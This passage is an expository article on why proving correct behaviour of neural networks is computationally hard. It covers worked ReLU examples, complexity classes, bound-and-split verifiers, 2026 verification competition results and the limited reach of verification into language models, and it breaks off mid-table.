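# Why enforcing correct behaviour in neural networks is computationally hard

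## What it means to guarantee a network's behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called its parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers through many small corrections, until the network does well on a collection of examples. A network can do very well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs, which matters when its output steers an aircraft or answers questions from the public. Formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs, has a stricter standard, which is a proof that the network meets a stated requirement on every input it could receive. But for many useful versions of this verification problem, no known algorithm is both correct and fast on every case, and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem requires) gives good reasons to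 think that none exists.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with a list of parameters θ (theta) computes a function f. Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which build f from weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, a and b, and three intermediate values, called hidden units: ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b). The output adds the first two and subtracts the third. The second minus the third is b, so the output is max(a − b, 0) + b. This short calculation proves a universal guarantee, that the network outputs the larger of its two inputs for every a and b.

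Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the numbers. With weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and a constant of 0.07 added at the end (the output bias), the network returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It seems to compute the maximum with slight errors. But on (100, 0) it returns 107.9, and on (−5, −3) all three hidden units give zero, so the output is just the bias, 0.07, when the maximum is −3. Although the network has only thirteen parameters, the first three tests revealed neither error.

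Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the usual procedure for finding a network's parameters θ. It needs a set of examples, each an input xᵢ with the desired answer yᵢ, and a loss function L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) that measures how bad the network's output on xᵢ is, for instance the squared difference from yᵢ. Gradient descent starts from random parameters, computes the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, moves θ a short step the opposite way, and repeats. In practice, each step uses only a random batch of the examples. Finding the best θ is generally hard, as Albarghouthi notes, and practitioners settle for one that is good enough.

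One step of this procedure on Bollig's second network can improve the output on one input and worsen it on another. On the example (4, 93), the desired answer is 93 and the output is 0.21 too low. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the output bias is twice the error, or −0.42, so a step size of 0.1 raises the bias from 0.07 to about 0.11. If nothing else changes, the output on this example moves closer to 93, but the output on (−5, −3) rises by the same amount, which moves it further from −3. The average loss does not reflect this second change unless the examples include a pair of negative inputs.

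### Two problems that look alike

Ordinary training tries to solve this problem:

> find θ that makes (1/m) · Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ), the average loss over m examples, as small as possible.

A guarantee asks for something else:

> find θ such that, for every x in X, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

Here X is the set of permitted inputs, f is the network with parameters θ, and φ (phi) is the specification, which states precisely which outputs are allowed for each input. X is usually infinite, or finite but far too large to list. A single counterexample, an input in X on which the network violates φ, makes the second statement false but may change the first quantity too little to notice.

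Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, write the guarantee in this form for classifiers, with φ requiring that the label stay the same in a small region around an input. They add that the problem usually also requires a minimum accuracy. Without this condition, a network that gives every picture the same label would satisfy the guarantee despite being useless.

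Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Over a billion uses, it fails about 1,000 times. A test on 1,000 random inputs has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure, and a 95 per cent chance would take about three million inputs. Whether the 1,000 failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. They are a nuisance if the system is misreading digits, but even one may be too many if it produces a working recipe for a weapon.

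In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore extrapolate from the test queries. For each one, they measure the probability that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to suitably transformed values of the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such a forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, but it is an estimate, and it assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. A universal guarantee would also cover a person who searches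 for a bad input instead of drawing queries at random.

### Writing the requirement down

Everything so far took φ as given. How hard it is to write φ down varies enormously from task to task.

Correct behaviour is relatively easy to specify for controllers. Albarghouthi splits a specification into a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One of his examples is a network that advises an autonomous aircraft how to avoid collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is high and the intruder's is low. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing is below 1,500. Both conditions are numerical comparisons, so φ amounts to a permitted output range. Choosing the right ranges still requires knowledge of collision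 avoidance, and even an expert may miss a case.

Correct behaviour is harder to specify for image recognition. Let c be a picture of a handwritten seven, made of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Albarghouthi's specification requires the network to give the same label to c and to every picture x whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel of c. This is also exact, but it is a stand-in for correctness because it only requires the label to be stable. If the network misreads c, a proof of stability shows that it makes the same mistake on every such x. The specification also leaves out a slightly tilted seven. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) set out to prove the stronger property that the output is correct, within a tolerance, on every input of interest. Defining those inputs required specifying all the relevant states of the world and the process that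 turns a state into an image. The paper did this for a network that estimates a camera's offset and viewing angle. Few tasks come with such a complete description of the world.

There is no agreed formal statement of "never helps anyone cause harm". Even "recognises dogs correctly" is hard to formalise. Bollig remarks that people who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. Harm is harder still to specify, because it depends on what a reader does with an answer, which is outside both x and f(x). Jones and colleagues had to work with proxies, such as the probability that a telltale keyword appears in the reply. One could put the keyword into φ, but the proof would then cover only the keyword, not harm. Albarghouthi counts himself among the researchers who argue that specification is harder than verification.

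### What a verifier can promise

Suppose that φ has been chosen and training has finished, so θ is fixed. A verifier is a program that takes the network, X and φ, and tries to prove that φ holds throughout X. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines the task as checking that an output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a box. A single input whose output exceeds the threshold is enough to prove the network unsafe, but a proof of safety must cover the entire box.

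*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, lets a verifier return three answers: holds, violated or unknown. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that reports "holds" after trying a million random inputs and finding no failure is not sound, because an input it didn't try could violate the property.

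Bollig's first network shows how a verifier can be sound and incomplete. Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the verifier tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each hidden unit separately. ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b) each lie between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−b) is 0, so the verifier places the output between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because a − b can be large only when b is small, and separate limits don't capture that connection. The verifier can prove that the output never exceeds 2, but it has to answer "unknown" when asked whether the output can exceed 1.5, even though it never does. Researchers call the larger set of values that the separate limits allow a relaxation.

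Complete verifiers exist in principle. Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network meets its specification, provided the specification can be written using linear inequalities and the usual logical connectives. The obstacle is therefore running time, which the proof does not bound.

Even a theoretically sound verifier can be wrong in practice, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that such verifiers may fail to cover every output a network can produce once deployed, and that every verifier its authors know of has this defect. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Benchmarks and competitions commonly check verifiers by comparing their answers, which is weak evidence of correctness if several share a flaw. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides networks that contain planted counterexamples,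 so a verifier that reports "holds" on one of these networks is certainly wrong.

### Kinds of question

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of their descriptions. Five classes cover most of what researchers have proved about guarantees for networks.

| Class | The kind of question | An example about networks |
|---|---|---|
| P | Can a fast procedure compute the answer? | What does this network output on this input? |
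| NP | Does a witness exist? | Does some permitted input break the specification? |
| coNP | Does no such witness exist? | Does every permitted input satisfy it? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Is there a choice that survives every challenge? | Are there parameters for which every permitted input satisfies it? |
| ∃ℝ | Does a system of polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution? | Do real-valued weights exist that fit these examples exactly? |

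"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. For a problem in NP, every "yes" has a short witness that a fast procedure can check, though finding the witness may take far longer. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" makes the formula true. For a problem in coNP, every "no" has such a witness. A counterexample is enough to refute a claim of safety, but there may be no comparably short proof that the claim is true.

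*Linear Objective Problems* (2026) defines Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma-two-p") as the class of problems in which an instance w is a "yes" exactly when there is a short string y₁ such that, for all short strings y₂, a fast check V(w, y₁, y₂) succeeds. In the guarantee problem, y₁ is the choice of θ and y₂ is the input that tries to break it. Even after θ is chosen, confirming that it works for every input is a coNP question. Marro and Lombardi explain that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, even a machine that could answer every NP question instantly would have no fast method for the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) calls Σ₂ᵖ the natural class for min-max problems, in which one party minimises what another maximises. It cites a seminar report which found that fifty years of methods for NP-complete problems do not carry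 over directly.

The complexity class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, concerns equations and inequalities whose unknowns can take any real value. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) gives x < y and x² = 2 as a small solvable instance. ∃ℝ contains NP because it can express satisfiability, with p = 1 for "p is true" and p = 0 for "p is false". It lies within PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists know little more about its position. They have not ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, but most think it unlikely because nobody has found short witnesses for its hardest problems. The class is relevant when a network's weights are the unknowns, because a network with several layers multiplies weights by one another.

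A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would then give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone in the field believes, then every algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers on some inputs or takes more than polynomial time on some, as *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains. This limit concerns the worst case, and other inputs may be easy. For example, almost all natural formulations of clustering (sorting data points into groups) as an optimisation problem are NP-hard, yet simple clustering programs regularly find the sensible groups in real data. *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability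 Assumptions* (2015) lists alternatives to worst-case analysis. One averages performance over a probability distribution of instances. Another, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the instance and then averages performance over small random changes to it.

Soltanalian applied smoothed analysis to verification and showed that its hardness does not always depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights, which noise would destroy. The proof turns a satisfiability formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer whose largest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. It starts from formulas in which u is either zero or at least m/10, two cases that are NP-hard to tell apart. The largest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30, and Gaussian noise of a small fixed size on every parameter changes the verdict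 with probability at most e^(−m/8). A complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

In these results, an adversary still chooses the starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and allows that fast methods may exist when the number of inputs is fixed or when training has created wide margins. Marro and Lombardi likewise picked networks to suit their reductions, without asking how likely training is to produce them. They defend the practical relevance of their result by analogy with Boolean problems, where the "exists, for all" kind is much harder in practice than plain satisfiability. The analogy is suggestive, but the evidence is about formulas rather than networks. A developer also has an advantage that the theorems leave out, since they need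 to verify only one good network and have some influence over which one.

How much that freedom helps depends on where the difficulty lies. The condition "for every x" requires checking all inputs of a network whose parameters are fixed. This takes more computation as the number of inputs or layers grows, and with each further step when the network runs in a loop. "Find θ" requires a search that can stall at poor solutions even when the goal is only a low average loss. A guarantee nests the check inside this search, and some training methods respond by favouring networks that are easy to verify. However good the search, φ itself may require an answer that no efficient computation can produce. It makes sense to ask whether a guarantee has to be built into the learned parameters at all, and what the hardness means for programmes that promise provable safety, only after understanding these difficulties.

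## Checking a trained network on every input

After training, the parameters θ are fixed, and a guarantee over a set of inputs X holds exactly when X contains no counterexample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that deciding whether X contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their proof translates satisfiability formulas into networks (result and proof as summarised by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Showing that X contains no counterexample is the complementary problem, so proving safety is coNP-complete.

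Part of proving that this problem is NP-complete is showing that whenever a counterexample exists, there is one with a short description that can be checked quickly. This needs proof because inputs are real numbers, which can have endless digits. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods quickly find a solution with a manageable number of digits or show that there is none. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the pattern. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. Many of them never occur, but nobody knows a fast way to find the relevant ones in every network.

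The other claim is hardness, and proving it means writing an arbitrary logical formula as a network.

### A formula written as a network

The construction behind Soltanalian's July 2026 noise theorem is small enough to check by hand. It starts from a formula made of clauses such as (X₁ or X₂ or X₃). Each clause has three parts, which are variables or their negations, and is true if at least one part is true. Each variable Xᵢ becomes a network input xᵢ, which can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and "not Xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ.

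Every clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them compute ReLU(v − ½), where v is the value of one part, and the output adds each of these with weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three values, and the output subtracts it. For the clause (X₁ or X₂ or X₃), this gives:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First three ReLUs, weighted | Fourth ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
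| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The fourth ReLU removes the surplus when two or three parts of a clause are true, so each clause contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

The network for a whole formula adds up the contributions of its clauses. Since clauses share variables and inputs can be fractions, some fractional input might score higher than every true/false assignment. Soltanalian rules this out by showing that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers a clause's contribution. Let a be the average of the clause's three values, and let d be the sum of their distances to the nearer of 0 and 1. The clause's contribution simplifies to min(a, 1/3) − d/3. If the clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, which is the most it can contribute for any input. If it is false after rounding,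 it contributes zero. In that case all three values were at most ½ before rounding, so each was equal to its distance from 0 and a was equal to d/3, which means the clause contributed at most zero then too.

Since rounding never lowers a contribution, some true/false assignment reaches the network's largest output. For a formula with m clauses, this output is m/3 if the formula can be satisfied and at most (m − 1)/3 if it cannot. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever exceeds (m − ½)/3 can therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

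With three variables, for example, there are eight possible clauses, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the largest output of the network for all eight clauses is 7/3. If we replace the clause that is false when all three variables are false with a copy of another clause, setting all three to false satisfies the whole formula and the maximum rises to 8/3. Each network has 32 ReLUs, and a verifier has to tell the two networks apart to determine whether the output can exceed 5/2. It is easy to try all eight assignments, but with 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰.

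The networks in this construction have one hidden layer, each hidden unit has at most three inputs, and all weights lie between −1 and 1, so hardness doesn't require depth or dense connections. It doesn't depend on this particular translation either. Soltanalian also describes a network built from a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some pairs. Each point becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each line adds |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the output, which takes two ReLUs to compute. The largest output is the greatest number of lines that can run between two groups when the points are divided in two. Finding that number is another classic NP-hard problem.

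### Why small noise does not help

Training would never produce a network with weights of exactly 2/3 and 1/3. However, Soltanalian's theorem, introduced earlier, shows that adding a little noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), does not make every starting network easy to verify.

The margin around the threshold and the bound on the noise both grow with the number of clauses, m. Because the formulas are either satisfiable or far from it, the network's largest output is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, above or below a threshold of 19m/60. The network has at most 14m + 4 parameters. Soltanalian bounds the effect of each on the output and adds up the bounds, which shows that the noise moves the output by no more than about 0.009m on average, roughly half of the margin. A sum of many independent contributions is rarely far from its average, so the noise is very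 unlikely to move the output across the threshold.

The proof depends on the margin growing with the network. Soltanalian also joined up to 128 copies of a small network and put a logical defect in only one of them, so the margin stayed fixed as the number of noisy parameters grew. The noise level at which his bound guaranteed an unchanged verdict half the time fell from about 0.00115 for one copy to 0.0000085 for 128. When every copy had a defect, that level barely changed. The bound therefore guarantees little noise tolerance for formulas that fail by a single clause, so the proof needs the wide gap.

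The theorem assumes that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. It comes from a single-author technical report, whose acknowledgments state that the author relied substantially on language-model tools to explore the proof and draft the text. The clause construction can be confirmed in a few lines, but the noise theorem relies on longer bookkeeping and deserves more caution until others have checked it. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out fast verification when only a limited number of ReLUs can switch between on and off.

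### Bounds and splits

Verifiers compute limits on a network's outputs that hold for a whole region of inputs, rather than trying inputs one at a time. If the limits are too loose, the verifier divides the region and computes limits for each part.

Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs are always on, so f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1. A verifier that uses interval bounds, the separate limits described earlier, finds that ReLU(x + 1) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1]. It then calculates a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 for the difference. These bounds are sound, but too loose to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.5.

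The verifier can then split the region at ½. On the left half, the two ReLUs lie in [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so the output lies in [0.5, 1.5]. On the right half, they lie in [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], so the output again lies in [0.5, 1.5]. Therefore f(x) ≤ 1.5 everywhere. This is the simplest form of branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds, discards every region on which they prove the property, splits the others and repeats. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it stops and reports that input.

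With n equal pieces, the upper bound in this example is 1 + 1/n. Proving f(x) ≤ 1.01 takes 100 pieces, and f(x) ≤ 1 is true but cannot be proved this way with any finite number of pieces. The amount of computation therefore depends heavily on the margin between the true output and the limit. It also depends heavily on the number of inputs, because cutting each of d inputs into n pieces makes nᵈ regions.

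As with Bollig's network, the separate limits do not capture the connection between the two ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how this error accumulates in deeper networks. To spread a verifier's work over two graphics processors, they replaced some of its intermediate bounds with intervals and compared the final bounds with those from a single processor. The difference was negligible for a network labelled 256×2, but reached 5.6 for 256×4 and 792 for 256×6. The bounds stayed sound, but a verifier is unlikely to prove anything with a bound that is off by hundreds.

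Better methods track how different values in the network depend on the same inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) represents a set of inputs by a zonotope, the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. In the example above, x is ½ + ½β and x + 1 is 1½ + ½β. Both ReLUs are on and leave these expressions unchanged, so β cancels in the subtraction and the output is exactly 1, with no split. Weighted sums lose no precision, but undecided ReLUs, whose inputs may be negative or positive, do. The method replaces each undecided ReLU with a straight line and adds an interval to cover the error.

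CROWN, which several current verifiers build on, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and expresses the final bounds in terms of the original inputs. If the ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which is exact at both ends and ½ too high at zero. The lower line is λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bounds. Any slope in this range gives a sound bound, so a poor choice loosens the bounds but cannot produce a false proof.

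How loose the bounds are also depends on how a network computes its function. A network can output the constant 1 without any ReLUs, and intervals would then give exact bounds. Albarghouthi describes a more general theorem that a given network can be approximated by another that is easy to analyse with intervals, but the known construction probably needs exponentially many units. He also observes that these methods can make absurdly large errors and still work well in practice. Training a network to take its bounds into account can make these methods more effective.

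### How the cases multiply

A verifier can also split the problem into two cases, one where a given ReLU is on and one where it is off. Once every ReLU is decided, the network is linear and the answer is exact, so this procedure is complete. But k undecided ReLUs can have 2ᵏ combinations of states.

Sometimes the verifier has to check every case. Suppose a network has k inputs between −1 and 1, computes ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each, and adds up the results. Each pair sums to |xᵢ|, so the output is at most k. Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs separately, which gives an upper bound of 2 for each pair. Fixing the sign of xᵢ makes one of the ReLUs zero and lowers the bound to 1. To prove that the output never exceeds k + ½, an interval-based verifier that splits on signs must fix all k signs in every branch, which makes 2ᵏ cases, or more than 10¹⁵ for 50 inputs.

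CROWN's lines settle this example without any split, because (xᵢ + 1)/2 and (1 − xᵢ)/2 add up to 1. But they have other bad cases, such as the network that subtracts |x₁ + … + xₖ| from the previous output, with k odd. Its output is twice the smaller of two totals, the sum of the positive inputs and the combined size of the negative ones. Because k is odd, there are at most (k − 1)/2 positive inputs or at most (k − 1)/2 negative ones, so the output never exceeds k − 1.

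Suppose a verifier tries to prove that this output is at most k − ½, using straight-line bounds and splitting on signs. These bounds let every undecided |xᵢ| count as 1 whatever value xᵢ takes. If the verifier has fixed fewer than half of the signs, the undecided inputs can cancel the fixed ones, making the subtracted term zero and leaving the upper bound at k. Every branch therefore needs at least (k + 1)/2 fixed signs, so the proof needs at least 2^((k+1)/2) cases, which is over two quadrillion for 101 inputs.

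A person can prove the same limit in three sentences, so this is a weakness of the method, and a cleverer verifier could avoid it. Developers have added many such improvements. NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU states it has found to be impossible, so it can skip whole branches later. Recent versions of the verifier α,β-CROWN derive extra inequalities from the cases already explored. The NP-completeness result implies that no collection of improvements will make a verifier fast on every network, unless P = NP.

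Modern verifiers also benefit greatly from hardware. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, α,β-CROWN uses large matrix multiplications on a graphics processor to bound thousands of cases at once. Memory then becomes a limit. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, and during branch-and-bound the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for each neuron take up even more. Adding hardware lets a verifier process more cases, but each additional undecided ReLU can double the number it must process.

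### What verifiers achieved in 2026

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the rules allow at most six hours in total for the instances in a benchmark. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with settings that the developers supplied. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scored nothing. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce a counterexample, which the organisers ran through the network.

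α,β-CROWN won, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The winner's results on five benchmarks show how uneven the difficulty is.

| Benchmark | Networks | Time per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
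| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | image classifier, 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| SAT ReLU | translated logical formulas, up to 35,000 parameters | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Vision transformers | image classifiers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
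| Certified training | image classifiers trained to be verifiable | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

The original verification runs on ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every instance within two minutes, and α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds on many of them.

SAT ReLU consists of random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, translated into networks by a method similar to the one above. Three other tools also solved all 100 instances. These results are consistent with worst-case hardness, because formulas of up to 100 variables are small for ordinary satisfiability solvers and random formulas are not necessarily the hardest.

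The two vision transformers were much harder to verify, even though they are tiny, with only two or three layers. Transformers use attention, an operation that weighs parts of the input against one another, and language models have the same basic design. These two classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The task was to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. The benchmark leaves out images that a basic form of CROWN could verify easily, so the winner's 61.5 per cent is not its success rate on ordinary images.

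Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision-transformer instances hold. It may be right, but the benchmark is poorly suited to confirming this because its designers had also removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample. They acknowledge that a tool that wrongly answered "holds" would therefore rarely be caught. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. Even the winner had one such answer, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply a proof with each "holds" that others could check independently.

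The certified-training benchmark also overrepresents hard cases, but the results from before the cases were selected are available. Konstantin Kaulen, who created it, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 per cent of the runs timed out (2,994 of 60,000). He then selected ten images per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The winner's score of 38 out of 60 therefore understates how well it performs on these networks.

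Leaving even five per cent of cases undecided can obscure which of two networks is better. The benchmark includes a narrow and a wide network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The verifier proved that the narrow network classifies 66.0 per cent of the test images correctly under every permitted change of pixels, compared with 60.3 per cent for the wide one. It ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent of the images for the narrow network and 14.3 per cent for the wide one. If the networks are robust on all of those images, the wide network is ahead by 74.6 to 72.6 per cent, so nobody knows which one is more robust.

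### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 instances. The comparison is imperfect because the specifications and the selection of images differ. But there is a general reason why parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

A verifier can treat a ReLU as linear if it is on for every permitted input, and delete it if it is always off. Only undecided ReLUs require an approximation or a split. The number of parameters mainly determines how much arithmetic it takes to bound the network once, which grows moderately. The number of times the verifier has to do this depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, the looseness of the bounds and the margin in the specification, and it can grow exponentially. Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow changes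 to only one pixel, which may leave most of the network's ReLUs decided.

Ladner and colleagues report more extreme cases. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 instances. Another uses a network with 275 parameters to check the stability of a drone controller. PyRAT, which came third overall and solved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 instances, solved only 8 of the 80 instances in this benchmark. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, so the difficulty depends on the method as well as the instance.

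Two networks can agree on every input and still differ in how hard they are to verify. The most direct evidence comes from the Relusplitter benchmark, which rewrites the networks in existing instances so that decided ReLUs become undecided but the function stays the same. For instance, a unit whose value z always lies between 1 and 3 can be rewritten as ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2. This equals z for every z, but both of the new ReLUs are undecided. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. The two leading tools solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes CROWN bounds without any splitting, solved 52.

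### How far verification reaches into language models

In the competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, the verifier checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters rather than a language model. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier then labels. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark provides the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings with the same meaning. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

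α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances. The property held in 418 of them and failed in 662, although the authors had used adversarial training to make the classifiers robust. A failure here doesn't necessarily mean that a user could write a sentence that fools the system, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Likewise, a proof covers a new rewording only if its numbers fall inside the box, and the model that produces those numbers remains unverified.

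Others have started to verify parts of language models themselves. Researchers often study what an attention head, one of the units that perform attention, does on a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that such findings also hold throughout a small neighbourhood of the input, using GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For the model's second layer, it examined 480 cases, covering five samples, twelve attention heads and eight positions. With a neighbourhood of radius 0.001, its zonotope-based method certified about 230 cases (47.9 per cent), while CROWN certified one (0.2 per cent). The new method does better partly because it preserves the connections between positions in the text as it carries the bounds through the first layer.

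The paper also applied its method to the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. Someone may have verified a larger component, since Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, on representing sets of values for large GPT models. The GPT-2 result covers only attention inside one layer. To prove something about the next word that the 124-million-parameter model produces, a verifier would have to carry its bounds through ten more layers. To prove something about a whole reply, it would have to repeat this for every word.

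## How dimension, depth and repeated use raise the cost

People call a neural network high-dimensional when it has many inputs, many parameters or many layers, and each of these makes a guarantee harder to compute in a different way. The number of inputs, d, determines how large an input space a proof has to cover. The number of parameters mainly affects how much arithmetic it takes to run the network or compute a bound once. The number of layers, ℓ, determines how many times the network can subdivide its input space.

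### Covering the input space

The most direct way to check every input is to cut X into small boxes and prove the property on each one. A box with a half-width of 0.1 is 0.2 wide, so five of them span the interval from 0 to 1, and 25 cover the unit square. Each additional input multiplies the number of boxes by five. Albarghouthi's pictures of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so covering all possible pictures takes 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The smallest number of boxes that cover a set is called its covering number. No other arrangement would use fewer boxes here, because each box fills only 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the volume.

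Nearly all of these boxes contain pictures that look like static. Researchers often assume that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The pictures for the camera network described earlier vary only in offset and angle, so a grid over those two values stays small however many pixels there are. But a proof needs an exact description of the surface, which nobody has for ordinary photographs, and an attacker can use pictures that don't lie near it.

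Dividing X into equal boxes is also wasteful. If the network is linear on a large part of X, a verifier can settle that part in one step, so it makes more sense to count the linear parts than the boxes.

### Counting linear regions

A linear region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps the same on/off state. Bollig's first network has three ReLUs, which allow eight on/off patterns, but the ReLUs switch only along the lines a = b and b = 0. These lines cross and divide the inputs into four regions, so only four of the patterns occur.

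In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds one flat boundary, which is a line with two inputs and a plane with three. With n ReLUs and d inputs, there are at most 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n boundaries. Theorists usually replace this sum with the estimate nᵈ. For 100 ReLUs, the sum and the estimate compare as follows.

| Inputs | Estimate nᵈ | Largest possible number of regions | Time at a billion regions per second |
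|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 5,051 | 5 microseconds |
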